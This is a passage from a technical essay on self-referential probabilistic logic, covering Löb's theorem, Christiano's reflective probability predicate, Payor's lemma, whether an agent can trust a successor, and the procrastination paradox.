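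It is tempting to blame this leak for the failure of Löb's proof, but at a threshold of 0.9 the proof fails elsewhere. When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence λ in the proof is equivalent to ¬□ₚλ, "the probability of this sentence is not above 0.9". This is a liar, so P(λ) = 0.9 and P(□ₚλ) = 0.1. The proof needs the instance □ₚλ → □ₚ□ₚλ of D3. In the models where □ₚλ is true, which have weight 0.1, □ₚ□ₚλ is false, because P is certain that its probability for □ₚλ is close to 0.1. So P gives this instance of D3 a probability of only 0.9. (If p is below 1/2, this instance of D3 holds and a use of D2 fails instead.)

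### How much D3 has to give way

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined how Löb's proof fares for probability predicates in general. He assumed that the system can prove versions of the three conditions with small margins:

1. If the system proves φ, it proves that φ has probability at least 1 − a, for any a > 0.
2. If φ has probability at least 1 − a, then it is almost certain that φ has probability at least 1 − a − b, for any b > 0.
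3. If φ → ψ has probability at least 1 − a and φ has probability at least 1 − b, then ψ has probability at least 1 − a − b.

Suppose the system proves "if Q has probability at least 0.90, then Q". Let L be equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then Q". Assume that L has probability at least 0.96. By condition 2, it is almost certain that L has probability at least 0.95. By condition 3, Q then has probability only slightly below 0.96, which is above 0.90, so Q follows. The system has therefore proved "if L has probability at least 0.96, then Q".

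To finish, it would have to prove the same conditional with 0.95 in place of 0.96, since that conditional is L. Using 0.951 would reduce the difference but not eliminate it, because condition 2 always needs some positive b. The loss in condition 3 caused no problem, because the difference between 0.96 and 0.90 was large enough to cover it.

Armstrong's counterexample shows that Löb's theorem itself fails for the predicate, not just its usual proof. Suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can refute 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.9. Since this refutes the condition, the system also proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem applied, the system would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind must therefore violate the theorem, and it cannot satisfy condition 2 with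 b = 0.

Christiano's P satisfies condition 2 for every positive b. If P(φ) is above 1 − a − b, then by outer reflection P assigns probability 1 to that inequality, and also to the statement that the inequality has probability close to 1. Otherwise, P(φ) is below 1 − a, and P assigns probability 1 to the condition's premise being false. P also satisfies condition 3 if the conclusion is allowed a further small margin. The condition it violates is the exact form of D3, where b = 0. The counterexample doesn't require an axiom about probabilities adding up to 1, because P(0 = 1) = 0 and so, by outer reflection, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('0 = 1') is below 0.9.

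### Sentences that say "I am probably true"

Löb's theorem implies that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The 2014 essay *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* resulted from an attempt to find a similar result for sentences H equivalent to "P('H') > a". Under outer reflection, such a sentence can have probability 0, a or 1.

The attempt to apply Löb's theorem to the predicate fails. Let θ be "the coin lands heads", with P(θ) = 1/2, and let L be equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1". Suppose P(L) is positive.

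1. By outer reflection, P is certain that P('L') > 0.
2. In every model where L and "P('L') > 0" are both true, "P('θ') = 1" is true as well. So "P('θ') = 1" has positive probability.
3. By the contrapositive of outer reflection, P(θ) = 1.

This proves that if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is what L states about P. If P could now assign probability 1 to L, it would also assign probability 1 to the coin landing heads. But P(θ) is 1/2, so P(L) must be 0. P therefore assigns probability 1 to L being false, although L is true when read as a statement about P's actual values.

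Outer reflection makes P certain only of facts stated with strict inequalities, but L amounts to "P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1", which concerns exact values. Rewording L does not help, because the proof needs the inequality for P('L') to be both strict and non-strict. Line 1 requires it to be strict. The step from the conclusion back to L requires the whole conditional to be strict, and because P('L') is in the "if" part, its inequality would then have to be non-strict.

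Some reflective assignments give H probability 1 and others give it 0, so no theorem of this kind could settle the value of H for every reflective P.

### Payor's lemma

Avoiding Löb's theorem also has a drawback, because programs that can read each other's source code can use the theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs can also cooperate using a lemma by James Payor, which states that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

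In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x is "everyone in the group cooperates". □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof is short:

1. x → (□x → x), by logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
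4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. x, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

This proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor D3. It applies D2 only to an implication already proved, so a weaker rule is enough: from φ → ψ, infer □φ → □ψ. Probability above a threshold should obey this rule, since if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

Demski made this observation in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023). He assumed two rules: from φ, infer P('φ') = 1, and from φ → ψ, infer P('φ') ≤ P('ψ'). He was unsure whether they were consistent with the other laws of probability. He noted that the 2013 theorem did not settle this, because it makes P accurate about its own values, and he needed P to be accurate about the rules those values obey. RKf shows that the two rules are consistent with those laws, because it contains the first rule, proves that ψ is at least as probable as φ whenever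 φ → ψ has probability 1, and has a standard model. Payor's lemma therefore holds in RKf for "probability above p".

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) claims that the lemma holds for Christiano's P itself. His proof treats "T proves φ" and "P(φ) = 1" as interchangeable. Demski objected that they are not, because P assigns probability 1 to the threshold-1 liar, which is neither true nor provable. Reading "⊢ φ" as "P(φ) = 1" throughout avoids this objection, but a smaller gap remains. Suppose P(φ → ψ) = 1 and P(φ) = P(ψ) = p. Outer reflection then allows models in which P('φ') is infinitesimally above p and P('ψ') is not. In those models □ₚφ is true and □ₚψ is false, so the weaker rule fails.

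This can really happen. Let E be equivalent to □ₚ(□ₚE → E), with p = 0.9, so that E meets the lemma's hypothesis, and let F be □ₚE → E. Restrict the fixed-point proof to assignments with P(E) = P(F) = 0.9. The sentences in Ref(P) keep P('E') and P('F') infinitely close to 0.9 but do not determine on which side they lie. So Q can put its weight on two kinds of model:

- P('F') is just above 0.9, so E and F are both true: weight 0.9.
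- P('F') is not above 0.9 but P('E') is, so E and F are both false: weight 0.1.

This Q again gives both E and F probability 0.9, so the fixed-point theorem applies. The theorem yields a reflective P with P(E) = 0.9, but the lemma would require P(E) = 1. For an arbitrary reflective P, the hypothesis guarantees only that x has probability 1 or exactly p.

Payor's lemma can still hold for a well-chosen P. One such P comes from closing T under Demski's two rules and considering only assignments that give probability 1 to all the results. The fixed-point proof still works because its finite table of rationals can be chosen to satisfy the finitely many equations and inequalities involved. The resulting P is reflective, and the lemma holds for every x for which its hypothesis follows from T by these rules. So Kumar's claim is true of some reflective P, but not all. He later added a note calling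 the framing of his post somewhat confused, but he stood by some of its core intuitions.

He applies the lemma to three agents who may have different thresholds, say 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Each cooperates if it assigns a probability above its own threshold to "if joint cooperation is more than 0.9 probable, then we all cooperate". A probability above 0.9 satisfies all three thresholds, so the lemma's hypothesis holds and they cooperate. A reader of Kumar's post extended this to unreliable agents. If each agent's probability of cooperating once its condition is met is only known to be above 0.9, the most one can conclude is that joint cooperation has a probability above 0.7. Demski remarked that this conclusion is less closely tied to what the agents actually do, since it is about a probability.

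These strategies work for a game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) looks for a general decision procedure based on the lemma but does not find one for the probabilistic case. The reference entry *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

### Giving up an axiom of belief instead

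Weakening the logic of belief also avoids Löb's theorem, without using probabilities. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that KD45, the usual logic of belief, includes all three derivability conditions and an axiom that beliefs are consistent. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem and that axiom together imply that the agent believes a contradiction. Armstrong used the same argument for probabilities. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has the same problem, since its axioms imply D3 and it also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true.

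Ahrenbach keeps D1, D2 and consistency for belief but drops D3. He instead requires that an agent believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. He rejects the stronger requirement that the agent believe it knows φ, because knowledge implies belief, so D3 would follow from that requirement.

This is enough for belief but not for knowledge. Ahrenbach still assumes that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Let σ be equivalent to "the agent does not know σ". If the agent knew σ, σ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know σ. This proves σ, so the agent knows σ, which is a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues cite this argument, due to David Kaplan and Richard Montague, as their reason for not letting probability 1 imply truth. The argument doesn't use D3, so Ahrenbach's logics are inconsistent with the self-referential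 sentences he insists on, even though they block Löb's theorem. His conditions on belief alone are consistent with such sentences, because "probability 1" in RKf satisfies those conditions.

An agent that drops D3 altogether may believe φ and have no view about whether it believes φ. Christiano's P gives up much less, because it satisfies D3 with any positive margin.

### Why this is not yet trust

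T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it proves φ. P, however, can assign probability 1 to □ₚφ → φ without assigning probability 1 to φ. With p = 0.9 as before, if P(φ) = 0.5, P assigns probability 0 to □ₚφ and therefore probability 1 to the implication. If P(φ) = 0.97, P assigns probability 1 to □ₚφ, so the implication has the same probability as φ, 0.97. But the implication is of little use, because it gives no new support for φ in either case.

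A1's situation is different because A1 does not yet know what A0 will believe. Suppose A0 will perform an action b only if it gives "b is safe" a probability above 0.9. A1 then needs to believe, for every b at once, that b is probably safe given that A0 will give "b is safe" a probability that high. Outer reflection relates P to its own present values, one sentence at a time, and it is a fact about P that P itself need not believe.

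Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin without real problems. His argument supports only the weaker claim that Löb's theorem does not rule out such trust. Yudkowsky was more cautious, writing in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until there was a computably specified version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. No program can compute P, so the first condition alone requires a different predicate.

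## Can the predicate endorse its own reflection principle, and so trust a successor?

A1 has to decide whether to build A0 before A0 has reached any conclusions, so it needs a view of what A0's confidence is worth. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft suggests a condition along the following lines. Let P₀('φ') be the probability that A0 will assign to φ. A1 trusts A0 about φ if, for every p,

P(φ | P₀('φ') = p) = p.

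The bar means "given that", so P(φ | ψ) is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ). On the assumption that A0 will give φ a probability of 0.95, A1 should now give φ the same probability. A0 may still be wrong about φ. The condition is van Fraassen's principle with a successor in place of the agent's later self.

P can approximately meet this condition on ordinary questions. Suppose A0 will inspect a bridge, and A1 gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.7. A1 also gives a probability of 0.6 to the inspection going well. A good result would raise the probability that the bridge is safe to 0.95, and a bad one would lower it to 0.325. A0 uses the same P as A1 and updates on the result. By outer reflection, P assigns probability 1 to the claims that P('the inspection goes well') is close to 0.6 and that P('the inspection goes well and the bridge is safe') is close to 0.57. A1 is therefore certain that,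 after a good result, A0's probability that the bridge is safe will be very near 0.95. If A1 assumes that this probability will be above 0.9, it is in effect assuming a good result, and its own probability on that assumption is also 0.95.

### Trust at a sharp threshold

The sentence G, "my probability is below 0.3", is harder. If A0 learns nothing new, P₀ is P, and the formula fails for G just as van Fraassen's principle did. G is certain given that P('G') is below 0.3, and certainly false given that P('G') is exactly 0.3 (if P gives that value positive probability). Trust still holds on an interval around 0.3, such as 0.29 to 0.31.

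Something similar is true of every sentence φ. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then by outer reflection P assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b. Conditioning on this therefore changes nothing, and P(φ | a < P('φ') < b) equals P(φ), which is between a and b. If P(φ) lies outside the range from a to b, the condition has probability 0, so the conditional probability is undefined. Trust can fail only if P(φ) equals a or b, because the condition may then hold in some of the models to which P gives weight and fail in others.

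Someone can construct this case deliberately, because a rule for action usually has a threshold. Suppose A0 performs b if and only if it gives "b is safe" a probability above 0.9, and an adversary makes b unsafe in exactly those cases. Then "b is safe" is equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is at most 0.9", and P gives it a probability of exactly 0.9. A1 sees a 10% chance that A0 will give "b is safe" a probability above 0.9 and so perform b. Given that this happens, the probability that b is safe is 0.

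One remedy is to blur the threshold, so that A0 becomes gradually more likely to act as its probability rises from 0.89 to 0.91.

Philosophers often state the principle with estimates instead of conditional probabilities. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) discusses a version in which a coherent agent's credences (its degrees of belief) must match its estimates of its future credences. P passes this test even for G, because it puts all its weight on values of P('G') infinitely close to 0.3, so its estimate of P('G') is 0.3, the same as P(G). But the estimate averages over values on both sides of the threshold, and a rule for action depends on which side the value is on.

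Critics of the principle object that the betting arguments for it assume agents are certain of their own credences. Zollman and Dorst find that the disagreement depends on whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences. For an agent that uses P, this can vary by case. In the adversary's example, the agent is certain that its probability is within any given distance of 0.9 but only 10% sure that the probability is above 0.9, so it does not know whether it will act.

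### What A1 would have to believe

For any single φ, then, coherence and outer reflection give A1 nearly all the trust it could want. But the argument for this was about P, from outside, and A1 needs to be able to make it too. The Vingean principle rules out going through A0's questions one at a time. A0 may also rely on the same argument when it builds a successor of its own, and A1 has to judge whether A0 would be right to do so. To make the argument in general, A1 has to believe both of its premises as statements about all sentences at once:

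- C: P is coherent.
- R, the inner reflection principle: for every sentence φ and all rationals a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

C puts the coherence conditions into the language, with a quantifier over sentences, and adds that every theorem of T has probability 1.

R looks almost the same as the outer principle, but it is a single sentence of the language, so P assigns it a probability. The outer principle is an infinite collection of facts about P, which can hold without P assigning them probabilities.

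Stuart Armstrong encountered this difference in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He had worked out that the threshold-1 liar has probability 1 and wondered whether the system could follow the same reasoning and refute the sentence. Christiano replied that it could not. The reflection principle is true for all sentences, but P assigns probability 0 to the statement that it is.

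If T describes the ordinary natural and real numbers correctly, one can add C to its axioms without this problem and repeat the existence proof. For any coherent P, interpreting the symbol P as P itself in the standard model makes C and every sentence in Ref(P) true. The set f(P) is therefore not empty, and Kakutani's theorem applies as before. The resulting P satisfies the outer principle and assigns probability 1 to its own coherence.

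### Why P cannot believe both

Let G now be the threshold-1 liar, equivalent to "P('G') < 1". Outer reflection forces P(G) to be 1. Take C and R as premises and reason inside the language:

1. Suppose that P('G') < 1. By C, probabilities are not negative, so −1 < P('G') < 1.
2. By R, P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1.
3. T proves that if −1 < P('G') < 1, then G. By C, G is at least as probable as "−1 < P('G') < 1", so P('G') = 1. This contradicts line 1.
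4. So P('G') is not below 1, which means that G is false.

T therefore proves "if C and R, then not G". If P assigned probability 1 to both C and R, P(G) would be 0, but P(G) is 1. So no coherent P can satisfy the outer principle while assigning probability 1 to both its own coherence and the inner principle.

Lines 1 to 3 repeat the argument that shows, from outside P, that P(G) = 1. An agent that believed C and R could apply this argument to itself and conclude that its probability for G is 1. Because of what G says, that conclusion is a reason to reject G. The outer principle is safe only if P cannot repeat the argument.

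Campbell-Moore can keep introspection because she states it with a truth predicate that applies to neither a paradoxical sentence nor its negation. The supposition in line 1 is such a sentence. P has no similar gap, because in each model P('G') is either below 1 or not.

P must assign probability 0 to the two principles both being true. C and R together imply that G is false, so P('C and R') is at most P('not G'), which is 0. If P('C') = 1, then P('R') must therefore be 0, as Christiano said.

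This stronger result ended a plan, which grew out of work with Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and through them about itself. The logic did not have to give its own reflection principle probability 1 at the start. If it gave the principle a probability of, say, 1%, one could condition on it by keeping only the models where it is true and rescaling their total weight to 1. The new assignment would give the old one's reflection principle probability 1. Repeating the step would add more reflective power each time, much as adding the soundness schema to T₀ gives T₁, then T₂ and so on. But computing P(φ | C and R) requires dividing by P('C and R'), which is 0. Evidence does not help, because conditioning on any sentence of positive probability leaves a probability of 0 unchanged.

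MIRI had announced the 2013 theorem as what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The language can express the claim that P is coherent and right about itself, but P assigns that claim probability 0. A1 can still trust A0 about the bridge, or about any other sentence whose probability A1 can work out, but it cannot use C and R to justify trusting A0 on questions it has not thought of.

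### An observer who believes both principles

An assignment can be certain of C and R if it gives up the outer principle. Suppose again that T describes the ordinary numbers correctly, and take a coherent assignment P that satisfies the outer principle. Let Q give probability 1 to every true sentence about arithmetic and P, and 0 to every false one, where the symbol P refers to the assignment just chosen. Q is certain of C because P is coherent, and certain of R because P satisfies the outer principle.

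Q describes P perfectly but is badly wrong as a description of itself. P(G) is 1, so "P('G') < 1" is false and Q(G) = 0. But Q assigns probability 1 to "P('G') = 1". If the symbol P is supposed to refer to Q's own probabilities, then Q assigns probability 1 to the claim that Q(G) = 1, even though Q(G) = 0.

The same holds for every coherent assignment that is certain of C and R, because lines 1 to 4 apply to all of them. Trust still fails for these assignments when intervals replace exact values, since G has probability 0 given that P('G') lies between 0.99 and 1.01. Believing the inner principle is therefore not enough for trust, because the derivation of trust on intervals used the outer principle, and an assignment can believe its probabilities are accurate when they are not.

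The observer's view also explains how R can be true of P even though P assigns it probability 0. Q describes a standard model, whereas all of P's weight is on nonstandard models, as *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* also proves.

One participant in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* preferred to accept P's assignments and treat one of the nonstandard models as the real world. On this view, the agent computes an endless series of approximations P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., and P('φ') stands for the series as a whole. P(φ) is the real number infinitely close to P('φ'). If the approximations for G rise towards 1 but never reach it, then G is true, and P correctly assigns it probability 1. Rejecting R is also correct, because a coherent series cannot both give G a probability below 1 and give probability 1 to the statement that G's probability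 is below 1. The participant called the idea handwavy and did not know whether formalising it would lead to anything.

### Allowing a margin of error

If exactness is the problem, one could weaken the inner principle with a small margin ε:

If a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

For any particular φ, a and b, every coherent P that satisfies the outer principle gives this sentence probability 1. Let ψ be the sentence "a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε", and suppose for contradiction that P gives positive probability to a < P('φ') < b and P('ψ') ≤ 1 − ε both holding.

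1. "a < P('φ') < b" would have positive probability, so by the contrapositive of outer reflection, P(φ) lies between a and b or equals one of them.
2. P(φ) then lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε, so by outer reflection P(ψ) = 1.
3. By outer reflection again, P is certain that P('ψ') > 1 − ε. This leaves no probability for P('ψ') being at most 1 − ε.

The threshold-1 liar sentence G causes no contradiction here. From P('G') < 1, the weakened principle implies only that P assigns probability close to 1 to the statement P('G') < 1 + ε, which is trivial because probabilities never exceed 1.

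However, A1 needs the weakened principle for all sentences at once, and P may be certain of it for each sentence that can be written down yet doubt the general statement. In the nonstandard models over which P distributes its probability, "every sentence" also covers nonstandard codes, and outer reflection imposes no conditions on those.

Whether some P could believe the general statement appears to be unsettled. One commenter on the impossibility result recalled that Christiano had a proof that no P can do so if ε is small enough, but did not remember the details. A reply sketched the idea, which is to build a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function without an approximate fixed point. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. An approximate fixed point is an input that the function moves by at most a small amount.

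The theorem behind P's existence seems to rule out such functions, but it treats two assignments as close if they agree well on any given finite list of sentences. A single ε for all sentences requires them to be close everywhere at once. On that stricter standard, such functions exist. Take endless rows of numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, ... between 0 and 1, and let the function turn each row into a new one:

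- Each new xₙ₊₁ is 2xₙ − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. This pushes numbers above 1/2 upwards and numbers below 1/2 downwards.
- The new x₀ depends on L, the highest level that the old row keeps returning to or approaching as n grows. It is 1 if L is at most 5/8 and 0 if L is at least 7/8, and it falls steadily from 1 to 0 in between.

No output changes by more than four times the largest change in the inputs. Suppose some row moved by at most 0.05 in every place. If x₀ is at least 0.95, all the later numbers are too, so L is above 7/8 and the new x₀ is 0, which is more than 0.05 from the old one. If x₀ is at most 0.05, all the later numbers are too, so the new x₀ is 1, which is also too far from the old one. If x₀ is between 0.05 and 0.95, L must lie between 5/8 and 7/8. Some number in the row is then above 5/8, and within three steps the row climbs to at least 0.95 and stays there. L is therefore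 at least 0.95, which contradicts its being at most 7/8. So every row moves by more than 0.05 in at least one place.

Getting from such a function to a contradiction in P's beliefs takes more work. One would replace each number in the row with the probability of a sentence about the others. The sentence for x₀ would then depend on what infinitely many probabilities do in the long run. The weakened principle makes an agent nearly certain of each probability separately, within ε, but an agent that violates the Gaifman condition can be certain of every instance of a generalization and wrong about the generalization. According to the reply, the argument needed a more careful check and may have ruled out only a slightly stronger principle, although the two principles were equivalent for the kinds of proof under consideration.

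Someone then asked whether ε could vary with φ. The reply was that this might work if ε were small enough for the liar sentence, but that no good rule for choosing ε was obvious. Any such rule would also have to be expressible in the language, because otherwise P could not believe a principle that uses it. But if the rule is expressible, the diagonal lemma allows a liar sentence that mentions it.

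## Why might an agent that uses the predicate put off acting for ever?

An agent needs enough trust in its successors to build them, but too much trust can keep it from ever acting. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button or wait. If it waits, its successor, an exact copy, faces the same choice at the next step. Each agent waits if it is sure that a later one will press the button.

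Fallenstein and Soares describe how such an agent might reason. If it waits, its successor will either press the button or wait, and the successor will wait only if it has found an argument that a later agent presses it. Either way somebody presses the button, so the agent concludes that it can wait. But every later agent can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in a note of that name, one of the workshop results listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

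The reasoning resembles a proof by induction with no base case. It shows that if the task will get done when left to the next agent, it will get done when left to this one, but it includes no step in which an agent does the task.

### Agents that act on proofs

The agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Later(n) is the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". Agent n searches all proofs in its theory up to some very large length. It waits if it finds a proof of Later(n), and presses otherwise.

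Suppose all the agents use the same theory T, and T includes its own soundness schema. T then has a short proof of Later(n):

1. Agent n+1 either presses or finds a proof of Later(n+1) in T.
2. By the soundness schema, if T proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1) is true.
3. In both cases some agent after agent n presses, so Later(n) is true.

Every agent finds this proof and waits. By Löb's theorem T is inconsistent, so it is no surprise that it proves something false.

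Without the soundness schema, line 2 fails. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. Suppose these agents cannot tell where they are in the sequence, so they all search for a proof of the same sentence S, "a later agent presses". Since they all act alike, S is true exactly if the search finds no proof of S. S is therefore a version of Gödel's sentence "this sentence is not provable". If the search found a proof of S, ZFC could also prove by calculation that it had, and so refute S. Assuming ZFC is consistent, the search finds nothing and the agents press.

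Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. An agent that cannot trust its successor has to do the job itself. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### The Procrastination Theorem

The procrastination problem also arises for consistent theories. In an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., where each theory proves the soundness of the next, no theory has to prove its own soundness. But according to Yudkowsky's note for MIRI, the Procrastination Theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that if all the theories in such a sequence extend PA, they all have only nonstandard models.

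The button gives a way to prove it. Let agent n reason in Tₙ, and let it press exactly if Tₙ does not prove Later(n), with no limit on the length of proofs. Inside Tₙ, one can argue as follows:

1. Either agent n+1 presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1).
2. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case Later(n+1) is true.
3. In both cases Later(n) is true.

So Tₙ proves Later(n). This holds for every n, so no agent presses, and every Later(n) is false. Each theory proves a false sentence about the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of it.

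One reader of Yudkowsky's note pointed out that an unstated assumption of the theorem is that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, that is, express which theory is number n. Otherwise the sentence Later(n) would not exist. The theorem does not apply to a sequence too irregular to define this way, but a computer program could not use such a sequence, because it has to work out which theory to give its successor.

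Choosing different theories therefore cannot repair Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence as long as each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next. Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories avoids the problem because each theory proves the next sound only for checkable claims of the form "for every ℓ". Later(n) does not have this form, since it is a claim that something happens at some time, so line 2 cannot be derived.

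### The same failure with Christiano's predicate

*Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (Fallenstein, 2014) showed that the procrastination paradox also arises for agents that use P, even though the existence theorem for P had offered hope of trust without proofs of soundness. Fallenstein and Soares write that the paradox affects Christiano's system in almost the same form as it affects proof-based systems.

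The result can be reconstructed from coherence and the outer reflection principle. Suppose the agents can look up the values of P, and agent n waits if P(Later(n)) is at least 0.9 and presses if it is lower. In the language, "agent n presses" is then equivalent to "P('Later(n)') < 0.9". The diagonal lemma allows this, although each agent's rule mentions the agents after it. Now consider the actual probabilities:

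1. Suppose P(Later(n+1)) is below 0.9. By outer reflection, P is certain that P('Later(n+1)') < 0.9. That is equivalent to agent n+1 pressing, so P is certain of Later(n), and P(Later(n)) = 1.
2. Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so by coherence P(Later(n+1)) is at most P(Later(n)).
3. Suppose P(Later(n)) is below 0.9 for some n. By line 2, P(Later(n+1)) is also below 0.9. By line 1, P(Later(n)) is then 1, which is a contradiction.

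Every Later(n) therefore has a probability of at least 0.9, and every agent waits. Only line 1 uses the reflection principle, which turns a fact about P's low confidence into certainty that the next agent will notice it and press. The proof does not need the inner reflection principle or any belief about soundness, and it works for any threshold up to and including 1.

The argument is even shorter if the agents cannot tell where they are in the line. They all ask about the same sentence S, "a later agent presses", which is true exactly if they all press. S is therefore equivalent to "P('S') < 0.9". This is a liar sentence, and P gives it probability exactly 0.9, which is just high enough for every agent to wait.

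Suppose we change the rule so that an agent waits only if the probability is strictly above 0.9. This works for the single sentence S, because P(S) is still 0.9 and the agents now press. In a numbered line, however, the outcome depends on which P the agents use. Some reflective assignments give every Later(n) probability 0.9, so every agent presses, but others give every Later(n) probability 1, so none of them press.

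### A shorter version with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves call the oracle, allows the same failure without nonstandard models. Let Bₙ be a program that returns 1 if agent n or a later agent presses. Bₙ first runs agent n's program and returns 1 if that agent presses. Otherwise it uses the oracle to draw a bit with the same probabilities as the output of Bₙ₊₁. It cannot run Bₙ₊₁ directly, because the chain of programs would never end if nobody pressed.

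Agent n asks the oracle whether Bₙ₊₁ has a probability above 0 of returning 0, that is, whether there is any chance that no later agent presses. It presses if the answer is yes. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is positive, but if it is exactly 0, the question is a borderline case and the oracle may give either answer.

Let bₙ be the probability that Bₙ returns 1, and suppose that some bₙ is below 1. Bₙ returns 1 whenever the bit it draws for Bₙ₊₁ would be 1, so bₙ₊₁ is at most bₙ and is also below 1. Agent n therefore gets the answer yes and presses. But then Bₙ always returns 1, so bₙ is 1, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore every bₙ is 1.

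So every statement "someone will press" has probability 1, and every agent's question is a borderline case. The oracle can answer no each time, and then nobody presses. The definition allows this because, if agent n waits, bₙ only has to equal bₙ₊₁, which holds if they are all 1. It would also hold if they were all 0, but then the agents would press. The oracle could also answer so that every agent presses, or only the seventh. By contrast, if the agents use P and wait when the probability is 0.9 or above, nobody ever presses, whichever reflective P they use.

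### Certain that it happens, but not at any particular time

If a reflective P gives every Later(n) probability 1, and each agent n again waits when P('Later(n)') is above 0.9, then by outer reflection P assigns probability 1 to P('Later(n)') being above 0.9, and therefore to agent n waiting. Every agent does wait, so P is wrong only about the line as a whole, because it also assigns probability 1 to some agent pressing.

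Such a P exists, because the fixed-point proof still works when restricted to assignments that give every Later(n) probability 1. Any finite part of Ref(P) involves only finitely many agents, so it holds in models where an agent further along the line presses. In the models that satisfy all of Ref(P), the agent that presses has a nonstandard number, which means it comes after every agent that anyone could count to.

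The Gaifman condition rules out this combination of beliefs. It requires the probability that some agent presses to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n agents does. For example, an agent can be certain that somebody presses if it gives probability 1/2 to agent 1 making the first press, 1/4 to agent 2, 1/8 to agent 3 and so on, because these add up to 1. But if it gives every agent probability 0 of pressing, it must also give probability 0 to "somebody presses".

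Coherence alone gives half of this condition. "Some agent presses" follows from "one of the first thousand agents presses", so it must be at least as probable. A coherent P that violates the condition therefore always assigns too high a probability to something happening at some time and, equivalently, too low a probability to something holding at every time. The first error leads an agent to procrastinate, and the second makes it too cautious.

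The outer reflection principle conflicts with the Gaifman condition even where there is no button, as the threshold-1 liar shows. The existence proof cannot simply be repeated with the condition added, because it relies on Kakutani's theorem, which requires a compact set, and the assignments that satisfy the condition do not form one. Suppose P₁ gives probability 1 to agent 1 alone pressing, P₂ gives probability 1 to agent 2 alone pressing, and so on. Each of these assignments can satisfy the Gaifman condition. But a subsequence of them converges, sentence by sentence, to an assignment that gives each agent probability 0 of pressing and "some agent presses" probability 1. This limit violates the condition, and it is the same belief that makes the agents wait.

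*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* traces P's nonstandard models to the assumption that the weights on models are countably additive. Without this assumption, there could be something like a random choice among all the ordinary numbers that gives each number probability 0, so the agent that presses could have an ordinary number. This changes how we can picture P's beliefs but does not help the agents, because each particular agent still has probability 0 of pressing.

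The Gaifman condition also makes P much harder to compute. Suppose P is right about every arithmetical claim that a finite calculation can settle. If "for some n, φ(n)" is true, one of its instances is true, and if it is false, all of them are false. With the condition, P is then right about every claim with one quantifier, then two, and so on through all of arithmetic. No program can approach such a P even in the limit, whereas at least one reflective P is limit computable. The condition also forces P to give probability 0 to some sentences that its axioms cannot refute, a conflict that *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of PA, but each number has probability 0 of coding a proof of a contradiction, so the sentence must have probability 0.

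Campbell-Moore can keep a version of the condition by using ranges. In her construction, Later(n) could become true only after a sentence saying that some later agent presses had become true, and that sentence would depend in turn on agents further along. No sentence in this sequence can be the first to get a truth value, so none ever gets one. An agent that waits only if "the probability is at least 0.9" has become true will therefore press. But it presses because, like the agents that use ZFC, it has no settled view of what its successors will do.

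### Utility that depends little on late actions

Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents' goals to continuous utility functions. Here, a utility function is continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a step after which nothing anyone does can change the utility by more than ε.

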